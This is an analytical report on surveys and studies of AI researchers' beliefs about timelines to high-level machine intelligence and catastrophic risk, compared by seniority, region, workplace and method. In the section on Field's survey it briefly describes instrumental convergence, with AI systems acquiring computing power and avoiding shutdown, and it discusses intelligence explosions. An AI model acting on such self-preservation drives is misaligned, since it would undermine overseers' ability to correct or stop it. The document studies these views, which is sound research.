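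This seems to fit the invested-skill theory, but staying also had a benefit, since researchers whose work stayed closer to their past work published more, both before and after 2012. However, after 2012, a score ten points higher was associated with a citation rank about 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference. This difference was near zero until 2015 and then grew, so researchers who carried on as before would have noticed little harm at first. When Bao and colleagues instead compared 926 pairs of researchers with similar records before 2013, the difference in citations was small enough to be due to chance.

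The measure compares researchers with their own past, so it cannot distinguish those who stayed with the losing method from those who stayed with the winning one. Someone who had worked on neural networks since the 1990s and continued to do so would also count as persistent.

The study gives little support to the idea that older researchers left and younger ones took over. Researchers in the cohort who stopped publishing at the two conferences tended to be more junior, less productive and less cited than those who stayed. The share of authors new to the conferences was not noticeably higher in the first years after 2012 than before. Career age had almost no relation to citations. However, Bao and colleagues did not ask anyone what they believed.

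The people who organised the new paradigm were also insiders. In 2013, LeCun, Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference devoted to deep learning. Only 65 members of the cohort, about 1%, submitted papers to the first meeting, but they accounted for 77% of the papers it accepted. This differs from the pattern Azoulay and colleagues found in biomedicine, where outsiders entered subfields after a star scientist had died. The insiders in machine learning founded ICLR while their critics were still alive and active, and the older conferences then moved towards its topics.

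### Attachment on both sides

Neural network researchers were at least as persistent as their critics. Rappa and Debackere asked them how long they would stay in the field if progress continued at its current rate. Pioneers planned to stay for more than ten years, and everyone else for two to five. Pioneers also differed from the others on ten of twelve possible reasons for quitting. Some of these reasons were social, such as the unfavourable opinions of leading researchers. Others, such as slow technical progress and rapid progress in rival approaches, were evidence about whether the method worked. The pioneers may therefore have been hard to discourage with evidence as well as with social pressure.

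The survey reached only people who were still publishing on neural networks in the late 1980s. It missed pioneers who had given up in 1972, so the respondents were bound to look determined. The figures do not show that the people who first took up neural networks were unusually stubborn.

Paradigm attachment means having more confidence in a paradigm than the evidence warrants. A researcher who was certain in 1975 that neural networks would succeed was therefore attached, even though the networks did succeed. At the time, there was no good way to train several layers, computers were far too slow, and rival programs did better. The networks' later success does not show that certainty was reasonable in 1975.

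But a researcher did not have to be certain to keep going. Someone who gave neural networks a 20% chance of working could sensibly spend a career on them if success would matter enormously and hardly anyone else was trying. The field benefits when a few people make such bets, because their work can show whether the majority was wrong. Long persistence is therefore weak evidence of attachment in either camp, unless there is also a record of how confident the person was.

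The neural network pioneers are also famous partly because their approach succeeded. Douglas Lenat, who was as patient as any of them, began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down common sense as a huge collection of logical statements. He worked on it until he died in 2023, but Cyc did not deliver the general common sense he had hoped for. Whether stubborn minorities look wise or foolish therefore depends on whether a history includes only people like Hinton or only people like Lenat. Working out how often such minorities are right would require a list of all the unfashionable programmes that people pursued for decades, and nobody seems to have made one for AI.

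Most researchers were right that the perceptrons of 1969 were very limited, but those who concluded that layered networks had no future were wrong. The evidence supported a claim about existing machines, which many people extended to the whole approach. Some of today's veterans think that critics of deep learning are repeating this mistake, while others think that its supporters are making the opposite one by inferring too much about the approach's general promise from particular successes.

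### Where the camps have merged

Some of the most capable recent systems combine neural networks with symbolic methods. In formal mathematics, a language model writes a proof in a language such as Lean, in which every statement has an exact meaning. A separate program, the proof checker, applies fixed logical rules to check whether each step follows from earlier ones. If a step fails, the checker returns an error, and the model tries again. Developers can also train the model further on the verified proofs.

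Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined neural and symbolic methods in 2024. So did AlphaGeometry 2, which paired a language model with a symbolic engine for geometry. Together, they solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score. Such combinations have since become common in mathematical research.

Each camp can find support in these results. A connectionist can point out that the network finds promising steps among an astronomical number of possible ones, which symbolic programs failed to do for decades. A symbolic researcher can answer that a proof is trustworthy only because a program built on explicit rules has checked it. As language models get better at finding proofs, more of the credit may go to the network, but there would still be reason to check the proofs.

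In mathematics, the checker also gives people from both schools a result they have to accept, whatever they think of how the system found it, as the ImageNet contest did in vision. Most of what people want from AI, such as good medical advice or a fair account of a political dispute, has no such checker.

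## Surveys of AI researchers compared by seniority

Surveys can record what researchers believe, while publication records show only what they worked on. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. The survey teams ask researchers who have published at leading AI venues when they expect machines to outperform people and what they expect to happen then. The teams published comparisons by seniority for 2016 and 2023.

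### How the surveys work

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of authors from two machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022. For 2023 it added two more machine-learning venues, ICLR and the journal JMLR, and two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both later surveys.

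| Survey | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML authors from 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Authors from 2022 at all six venues | 2,778 | 15% |

A fourth survey followed in 2024, which AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports.

The team tried not to attract only people with strong views. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and the team paid respondents $50 for about 15 minutes' work. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end.

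The main timeline question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to judge feasibility rather than adoption.

There were two versions of the question, which the team assigned at random. In 2023, half of the respondents gave the number of years until they would put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, each person supplied three points, and the team fitted a smooth curve *F*ᵢ(*t*) to them, giving person *i*'s probability that HLMI exists within *t* years. The group's forecast is the average of these curves,

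*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(*t*),

and the headline date is the point at which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%.

The headline date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when respondents' average probability reaches 50%, may not match any one researcher's forecast. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance within 20 years and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%. Senior researchers could therefore be more divided than junior ones even if both groups have the same headline date.

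### Seniority and timelines

For 2016, Grace and colleagues estimated how forecasts varied with several characteristics at once. In simplified form, their model is

log(*T*ᵢ) = *a* + *b*₁*S*ᵢ + *b*₂*C*ᵢ + other terms,

where *T*ᵢ is the number of years until person *i* gives HLMI a 50% chance, *S*ᵢ is years since starting a PhD, and *C*ᵢ is the logarithm of the person's citations. Both *S*ᵢ and *C*ᵢ are in standard deviations. The other terms cover gender, the version of the question and the region where the person was an undergraduate.

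The estimate for seniority was 0.097, with a standard error of 0.131 and a *p*-value of 0.47, so chance alone would often produce a link this strong. Because the model uses logarithms, an estimate of 0.097 multiplies the forecast by *e*^0.097, or about 1.10, for each standard deviation of seniority. A standard deviation was about nine years, judging from the team's comparison of respondents with non-respondents, so nine more years of career went with a forecast about 10% longer. The table converts the other estimates the same way.

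| Difference between two respondents | Change in years until HLMI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| About nine more years since starting a PhD | +10% | −15% to +42% |
| One standard deviation more citations (log scale) | −10% | −30% to +17% |
| Asked for years instead of probabilities | −29% | −49% to −1% |
| Undergraduate in Europe instead of Asia | +68% | +10% to +156% |
| Undergraduate in North America instead of Asia | +186% | +90% to +330% |

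Someone who would otherwise say 40 years would say 44 with nine more years of seniority, though the data are compatible with anything from 34 to 57. A decade of experience therefore doesn't typically double a researcher's timeline, but it could have a moderate effect in either direction.

The model also compares people with equal numbers of citations, which is slightly odd because citations accumulate over a career, so veterans with few citations and beginners with many are both unusual. However, the team also divided respondents into four groups by seniority alone, then by citations alone, and found no relationship with timelines in either case.

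The 2023 survey also found no significant effect of time in the field or citations on forecasts of HLMI. It had 2,778 respondents, but the comparisons covered only 208 people for time in the field and 229 for citations, with between 36 and 65 people in each quarter of the sample. If forecasts were about as scattered as in 2016, a rough calculation suggests that comparing the top and bottom quarters would more often than not miss a real gap of 50%. The 2023 result therefore adds less to the 2016 one than the survey's size would suggest.

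The finding still counts against the claim that scepticism about AI is mostly a matter of age. If senior researchers as a whole expected HLMI much later than junior researchers, the 2016 and 2023 surveys should have shown some sign of it. Messeri's study of earth scientists suggests that a survey could miss an age gap if it was taken while the gap was reversing, but this is unlikely to have happened in both years.

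The effects of experience and of starting year could also cancel out in a single survey. Suppose each year of experience added 1% to a person's timeline, while each year's new researchers started with a timeline 1% longer than the previous year's. Seniors and juniors would then give the same answers. The surveys contain no evidence of such a balance, but they can't rule it out.

Some veterans may doubt AI because they have lived through failed booms, and respondents' experience of progress gives a little evidence about this. In 2016, 67% of respondents said that machine learning had progressed faster in the second half of their career, and only 10% said the first half. But the median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing two three-year stretches of the deep learning boom. Few could have been comparing the boom with a period of disappointment.

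### Whether researchers expect HLMI just before they retire

A popular joke is that AI experts predict human-level AI will arrive shortly before they retire, or just in time to save them from death. The version about death is sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law. If the joke were true, career stage would strongly affect timelines, and older researchers would expect human-level AI sooner than younger ones.

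In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of dated AI predictions by experts and others. Where they could estimate a predictor's remaining life expectancy, they compared it with the predicted wait for AI and found no tendency for the two to match. More noticeably, over a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. These predictions are a poor guide to the views of researchers in general because they come only from people who chose to make them publicly.

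The AI Impacts surveys also allow a test of whether researchers expect HLMI to arrive just before they retire. Suppose a career lasts 40 years from the start of a PhD. The average respondent in 2016 had started 8.6 years earlier and so had about 31 years left, while someone nine years more senior had about 22. If both expected HLMI just before retiring, the senior person's forecast would be nearly 30% shorter. The senior person's forecast was instead estimated to be 10% longer, with a confidence interval that extends only to 15% shorter.

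Another problem for the hypothesis is that forecasts vary widely with the question asked, while a respondent's retirement date stays the same. In 2023, some respondents were asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave this a 50% chance within 93 years, compared with 24 years for HLMI. Respondents hadworked in their area for a median of five years, so the two dates can't both reflect when they expected to retire.

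This evidence counts against a general rule, but some people may still reason this way. If a third of respondents did, and seniority did not affect the others' forecasts, nine more years of seniority would shorten the average forecast by about 11%. The 2016 data are consistent with an effect of that size.

### Larger differences by region and wording

A respondent's region of undergraduate study predicted timelines far better than seniority did. In 2016, the combined forecast reached a 50% probability after 30 years for people who had studied in Asia and after 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was similar between the two largest national groups, with medians of 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

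The size of the gap between Asian and North American researchers depended on the question. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in about ten years. For the full automation of labour, the Asian group forecast 104 years and the North American group 169. Perhaps the groups differed most where there was least evidence, though they also disagreed about shop workers. The Asian group expected machines to match them in 10 years, and the North American group in 20.

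The 2023 survey again found that people who had studied in Asia gave earlier forecasts than everyone else, by 11 years. Their median probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was also higher, at 10% compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Grace and colleagues do not establish why. The differences could reflect national attitudes to technology, teaching, or which students go on to publish at these conferences. Undergraduate region is also a stand-in for where people come from, and many of those who studied in Asia now work elsewhere.

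These differences show that a researcher's background can be related to forecasts independently of career stage. They can also distort comparisons between senior and junior researchers. If a field has recently recruited many people from Asia, its juniors will have shorter timelines on average, even if views within each region don't vary with age. The 2016 model adjusts for this, but the simple comparisons from 2023 do not.

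The wording of the question also affected the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Because the team randomly assigned the versions to groups of more than 800 people, the wording must have caused nearly all of this difference. A perfectly consistent forecaster would give matching answers to both versions, since they ask about the same beliefs.

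If a researcher's estimate of the years until HLMI doubles when the question is rephrased, the estimate is not a firmly held belief. This makes it harder to detect attachment to a paradigm from the dates researchers give. A researcher may be quite sure that neural networks will never reason reliably, for example, and still have no settled idea of whether HLMI is 30 or 60 years away. Questions about the methods themselves would be a better test of attachment.

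### Seniority and risk

Respondents to the 2023 survey also divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that HLMI will exist at some point. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* lists the share of respondents in various groups who gave the worst outcome at least 5%.

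| Group | Share giving at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|
| All participants | 57.8% |
| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in current field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in current field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in current field | 48.0% |

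AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect. When seniority is measured by PhD date or citations, the most senior groups are within about three percentage points of the overall figure. But the share falls steadily with time in the field, and among those with 20 or more years it is almost ten points below the overall figure. The most senior groups are below the overall figure on all three measures, though the measures are not independent, since many people with long careers also have many citations.

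The groups overlap, which makes the differences look smaller than they are. Everyone with 20 years in the field is also in the groups with 10 or more and 5 or more, and the first row includes them all. Separating the groups requires their sizes, which the table omits. The comparison of timelines had data on time in the field for 208 of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question. If the proportion was the same among the 2,704 who answered the question about outcomes, the figures for time in the field would rest on about 330 people. For illustration, suppose these 330 matched the overall figure of 57.8% and were distributed as follows.

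| Years in current field | Invented number of people | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 130 | 63% |
| 5–9 | 100 | 57% |
| 10–19 | 70 | 53% |
| 20 or more | 30 | 48% |

The gap between the newest and the most experienced researchers would then be 15 points rather than 10. But with only 30 people in the most senior group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −5 to 35 points. That group would need about 100 members before its difference from the overall figure was unlikely to be due to chance.

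If the groups really are this small, there is too little data to tell whether experience has no effect on perceived risk or a large one, so "no clear effect" would be a fairer description than "little effect". If the groups are much larger, the decline is probably real. The team has published the anonymised answers, and AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announces open-source code by Tom Adamczewski for analysing them, so others can calculate the uncertainty.

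A threshold of 5% also discards a lot of information. Because the median answer was exactly 5%, many respondents were at the threshold. Someone who moved from 5% to 4% would leave the worried group, while someone who moved from 5% to 50% would stay in it. Average probabilities for each experience band would be more informative.

Because the question told everyone to assume that HLMI will exist, the table says nothing about whether experience makes people doubt AI's potential.

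If veterans really are less worried, it may be because they have heard earlier warnings that didn't come true, trained before catastrophic risk was a common topic among AI researchers, or thought less about the subject.

### Having thought about the subject

The surveys asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The options ranged from "very little", for people who could not remember thinking about the topic, to "a great deal", for those with a particular interest in it. "A lot" meant having thought about it enough to form views. In 2023, only 10.3% chose "a great deal".

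Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. However, the figures in their article are inconsistent with one another, as they were in the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| Answer | Little or very little thought | A lot or a great deal of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving over 10% to an extremely good outcome | 68% | 41% |
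| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 15% |
| Share giving over 10% to an extremely bad outcome | 34% | 71% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% |

The shares and the medians come from separate tables, and the second table labels the groups only as having thought less or more. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, its median must also be above 10%, but the median in the article is 5%.

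The overall results suggest that the 71% is wrong. Among all 2,704 respondents, 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In the group that had thought a lot, 71% of the 1,113 members would be 790 people, and in the group that had thought little, 34% of the 621 members would be 211. That leaves only about 30 such people among the other 970 or so respondents, most of whom had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. They are unlikely to have been so much less worried than both other groups.

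All the figures would be consistent if someone had swapped the two shares in the right-hand column and if "over 10%" should read "at least 10%". The share giving at least 10% to an extremely bad outcome would then be 34% among people who had thought little, 41% among those who had thought a lot, and about 37% among everyone else. This reconstruction does not come from the survey team, but it suggests a much weaker link between how much people had thought and how they answered than the published 34% and 71% do.

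Answers to a different question support a modest link. The median probability respondents gave for AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 9% among those who had thought a lot or a great deal about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little or very little about it.

Even this difference has two possible explanations. Thinking about the subject may lead people to take the danger more seriously, or people who are already worried may think about it more. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which is correct. Following the same people before and after they first studied the arguments would help distinguish the two.

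The low-thought group's median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. This makes it less likely that the overall figure is high only because worried people were keen to take part, since people who had thought little about the subject are unlikely to have joined out of worry. However, casual answers to an unfamiliar question may not be worth much as forecasts.

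Differences in how much researchers have thought about the long-run effects of superhuman machines also complicate the comparison by seniority. Someone who has worked on image recognition for twenty years may have spent less than an hour on the subject, while a student may have discussed little else. Comparing senior and junior researchers who have thought about it equally would show whether time in the field itself matters.

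### Who the surveys miss

Senior researchers were less likely to respond to the surveys. In 2016, respondents averaged 8.6 years in the field and about 2,700 citations, compared with 11.1 years and about 4,500 citations for a random sample of non-respondents. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

The lower response rate among highly cited authors should hardly affect the overall results. Suppose 15% of the authors invited in 2023 had more than 1,000 citations, but they made up only about 10% of respondents because fewer of them replied. If their views on some question differed from everyone else's by ten percentage points, the overall figure would be off by only half a point. The comparison by seniority is more vulnerable because it depends on the few senior people who did reply. If busy professors answered only when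 the subject interested them, those who replied may not be typical of their generation.

A more serious problem was that invitations went only to people who had recently published at the chosen venues. This excluded researchers who began with symbolic AI in the 1980s, lost interest as neural networks took over and moved into software or management. It also excluded critics who now write books instead of conference papers. The charge of outdated training is mostly about these two groups.

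An invented example shows how large this bias could be. Suppose 100 people began PhDs in AI in 1996, and half of them now doubt that deep learning will lead to HLMI. If a tenth of the doubters and half of the others still publish at these venues, a survey would reach 5 doubters and 25 others, and would estimate doubters at 17% of this generation instead of 50%. If 17% of today's students were also doubters, the survey would find no difference between the generations, although the true gap was 33 points. The survey could instead overstate doubt among veterans if the most confident of them had left for companies that publish little.

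The measure of experience, "years in current field", has a similar weakness because it can restart when someone changes field. A veteran of symbolic AI who took up deep learning in 2015 could count as having eight years of experience in 2023, the same as some people who had just finished their PhDs. Researchers who switched paradigms may therefore be mixed in with junior researchers, although they would be especially informative about whether people can abandon an old paradigm.

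The wider choice of venues in 2023 is only partly reassuring. AAAI and IJCAI publish a good deal of work on logic and planning, and respondents who had not published at NeurIPS or ICML expected HLMI at almost the same time as those who had. But both groups were active researchers. Surveying a whole generation would require starting from an old list, such as everyone who published at AAAI in 1996, and finding those people wherever they work now.

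## Surveys, interviews and structured debates compared by school and workplace

The AI Impacts surveys found no clear link between how long researchers had been in the field and when they expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A better predictor may be a researcher's intellectual community, meaning the people whose work they read, whose meetings they attend and whose opinions affect their career. That community might be a university department, a company or a circle of safety researchers.

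Two communities may disagree for three reasons. Joining a community may change what people believe, people may join because of what they already believe, or one community may know something the other doesn't. The best test would be to follow researchers who move between communities. If only convinced people join AI companies, their views should change little after they arrive. If sceptics join and gradually become convinced, either their colleagues or new information could be responsible. If it was the information, publishing it should convince outsiders too. In most of the available surveys and interviews, people were questioned only once, so the results are only weak evidence for any of these explanations.

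### Safety researchers and their colleagues

Answers to Field's survey of 111 AI experts fell loosely into two clusters. People who agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own also tended to agree that we can always turn off AIs that misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view of AI. In the opposing "uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

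Safety researchers leaned strongly towards the second view. The table shows average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
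| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Academics and people in industry differed by less than half a point on each of these statements, while safety researchers differed more from both groups on most of them. Safety researchers also had more confidence in existing methods, so they were concerned about risk and also expected AI to become highly capable.

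The safety researchers' averages come from only seven people, so one person moving from 1 to 5 would shift an average by more than half a point. The gap of about 1.7 points on whether catastrophic risks are overstated is still too large to attribute to chance, but it may reflect the fellowship that supplied most of the safety researchers more than the profession. Field did not report beliefs by years of experience, so the survey can't show whether type of work predicts beliefs better than seniority.

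Field also asked how well respondents knew several ideas from safety research, including *instrumental convergence*, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. For example, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a factory would both have reason to acquire computing power and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave them those goals, because each could do more with extra computing power and nothing once switched off. In the survey, 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard of it.

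The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Among those who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Other links were weaker. For example, familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

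The safety researchers alone could produce much of that correlation. If their familiarity ratings were two points higher than everyone else's on the five-point scale, and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3, the correlation would be about −0.16 even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research more than from disagreement with its premises. But some people may have learned about safety research because they were already concerned, and the same may be true of the AI Impacts respondents who had thought most about the subject. People who join a safety group also learn its opinions, not just its vocabulary. People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents in Field's survey were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that self-preservation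 drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what the idea predicts.

Field also tested the effect of information more directly by randomly assigning each survey respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the data were too weak to show that the readings had any effect. This is some evidence against the idea that sceptics are unconvinced only because they haven't met the arguments. However, a short excerpt is a poor substitute for months of reading, and only 87 people, about 22 per text, continued past this point.

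### Frontier companies and universities

Field's industry respondents did not differ from the academics, but most AI companies do not build the most advanced models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, including some from companies that do. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four had previously worked at one. Nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits.

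The interviews were about whether AI will automate AI research and so cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems design better and better AI systems until people are no longer needed. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself. The interviewees disagreed more about how hard it would be to reach that point. Most of the frontier researchers saw a clear path through steady improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. Academics were also more sceptical of explosive growth.

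Participants offered all three explanations for this divide. Some described a difference in culture. One professor said that in academia, people who don't criticise seem not to know enough, and a PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion there could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At one frontier company, leaders raised it themselves and encouraged staff to think about it. These remarks are evidence of what people feel able to say, so an academic who keeps quiet about an intelligence explosion may still expect one.

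Participants at frontier companies also mentioned selection, saying that "deep believers" often leave academia to join them. A former frontier researcher gave the third explanation, that insiders have seen first-hand how fast AI has improved and how earlier objections proved false. Insiders probably knew more than academics about recent progress, but nobody had seen an intelligence explosion. More sceptical participants pointed out that companies that depend on investors have a reason to exaggerate.

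Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and only four expected public release. If companies keep these models internal, outsiders will know less about them and find it harder to check whether insiders' confidence is justified.

People who have left frontier companies could help separate the explanations, because they have insiders' experience but no longer work among them. The four in this study had mixed views on how clear the path was, but that is too small a sample to settle the question.

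The more senior academics were not consistently more sceptical. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while one PhD student doubted that the language models of the time could produce paradigm-shifting ideas.

Field and colleagues found participants through publications, workshops and personal contacts, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part. They also used a language model to sort participants' positions into categories. The interviews are therefore better evidence of the reasons people give than of how common each view is.

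### Commitment to a method

The claim that researchers are attached to a paradigm concerns their methods more than their employers. AAAI, the learned society that runs the AAAI conference, surveyed researchers for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that the survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Most respondents (76%) thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to achieve AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that over 60% also thought a system approaching human-like reasoning would need a large symbolic component.

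Some respondents may have been defending their own symbolic methods. But people trained in deep learning can also doubt that scaling alone will be enough, and they may still expect AGI soon if they think the missing ideas will come soon. The 76% figure does not establish a gap between universities and companies either. Given the make-up of the sample, at least about 64% of the academics must have doubted scaling, but anywhere from none to all of the company researchers could have doubted it.

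*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of natural language processing (NLP) researchers from before the release of ChatGPT. It analysed answers from 327 active researchers, about 5% of those eligible. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to solve any important problem in the field. Half thought that some problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax.

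Opinions about methods were correlated. People who thought that a language model trained only on text could understand language were less likely to think that linguistic structure is necessary (a correlation of −0.38) or that the field focused too much on scale (−0.35). Personal characteristics predicted answers less well. The strongest correlation with a personal characteristic was −0.25, between working in industry and believing that private firms have too much influence on the field. 82% of academics believed this, compared with 58% of people in industry.

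None of the ten strongest correlations with personal characteristics involved career stage. The weakest of the ten was 0.19, so any correlation with seniority was probably no stronger. But gender had a correlation of 0.19 with the belief that linguistic structure is necessary, which 65% of women and 42% of men held. A gap of nearly 20 points between senior and junior researchers could therefore have been too small to make the list.

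Where people worked made a larger difference on some questions. In the United States, 61% agreed that a language model trained only on text could understand language in some sense, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers on both continents could read the same papers, so better information probably doesn't explain the gap. Local colleagues may have influenced their views, or the two groups may have meant different things by "understand", which the survey deliberately left undefined.

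Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how others would answer. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling would be enough, but only 17% did. If researchers simply adopted the views they thought were common around them, support for scaling should have been much higher. Respondents may have misjudged their own community because supporters of scaling were more vocal than its critics.

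### Four communities polled in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) compared four communities around the time deep learning began its rise. It defined HLMI as a machine able to match or exceed an ordinary person's performance in most occupations, which is a less strict definition than the one AI Impacts later used.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability that HLMI has an extremely bad outcome |
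|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| Participants in two conferences on AGI | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The most cited authors were senior and older than the average academic, while the Greek association admitted any published AI researcher. The two groups gave the same median year, and their average probabilities of an extremely bad outcome were two percentage points apart, which suggests that seniority made little difference. Participants in the AGI conferences gave probabilities three to four times as high, so community seems to predict views on risk better than seniority does. However, the most-cited and Greek groups had fewer than 30 replies each, and Müller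 and Bostrom did not report the Greek researchers' ages.

Selection probably explains much of the difference. People went to the AGI conferences because they already thought general AI was worth pursuing, and one of the two meetings was about its impacts and risks. Access to secret systems can hardly explain the difference, since nobody in 2012 had anything close to HLMI.

The philosophy conference attracted many critics of claims that AI would progress easily, yet its participants gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 18%. But the poll probably missed some of the firmest sceptics. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI who had given a keynote at the conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other people who had not replied and got only three more responses, too few to show whether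 non-respondents were more sceptical.

The poll is also a small but direct test of whether researchers' preferred methods are related to their timelines. Respondents could choose several approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. About 40% chose neural networks and 21% chose logic-based systems. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between these choices and the dates given. That may be because supporters of every approach could still hope in 2012 that theirs would succeed. Once neural networks had pulled ahead, people who preferred other methods had more reason to expect delays.

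### Eight weeks of structured argument

If communities disagree because they have different information, they should agree more after sharing it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an attempt to make this happen, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven participants were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers) by 2100, and eleven were concerned that it would.

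Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, and two were experts on the subject. The concerned participants were all experts, referred by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The organisers chose people for their opinions, so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far superforecasters and experts differ in general.

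For eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find *cruxes*, questions mostly due to be answered by 2030 whose answers would change their estimates for 2100 as much as possible.

The median sceptic's estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention policymakers and the public gave AI risk after GPT-4's release. To reach 20%, the median sceptic would still have needed evidence that was about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not.

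Small shifts are common in such exchanges. In a forecasting tournament the year before, specialists and superforecasters also did not materially change each other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations more generally. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

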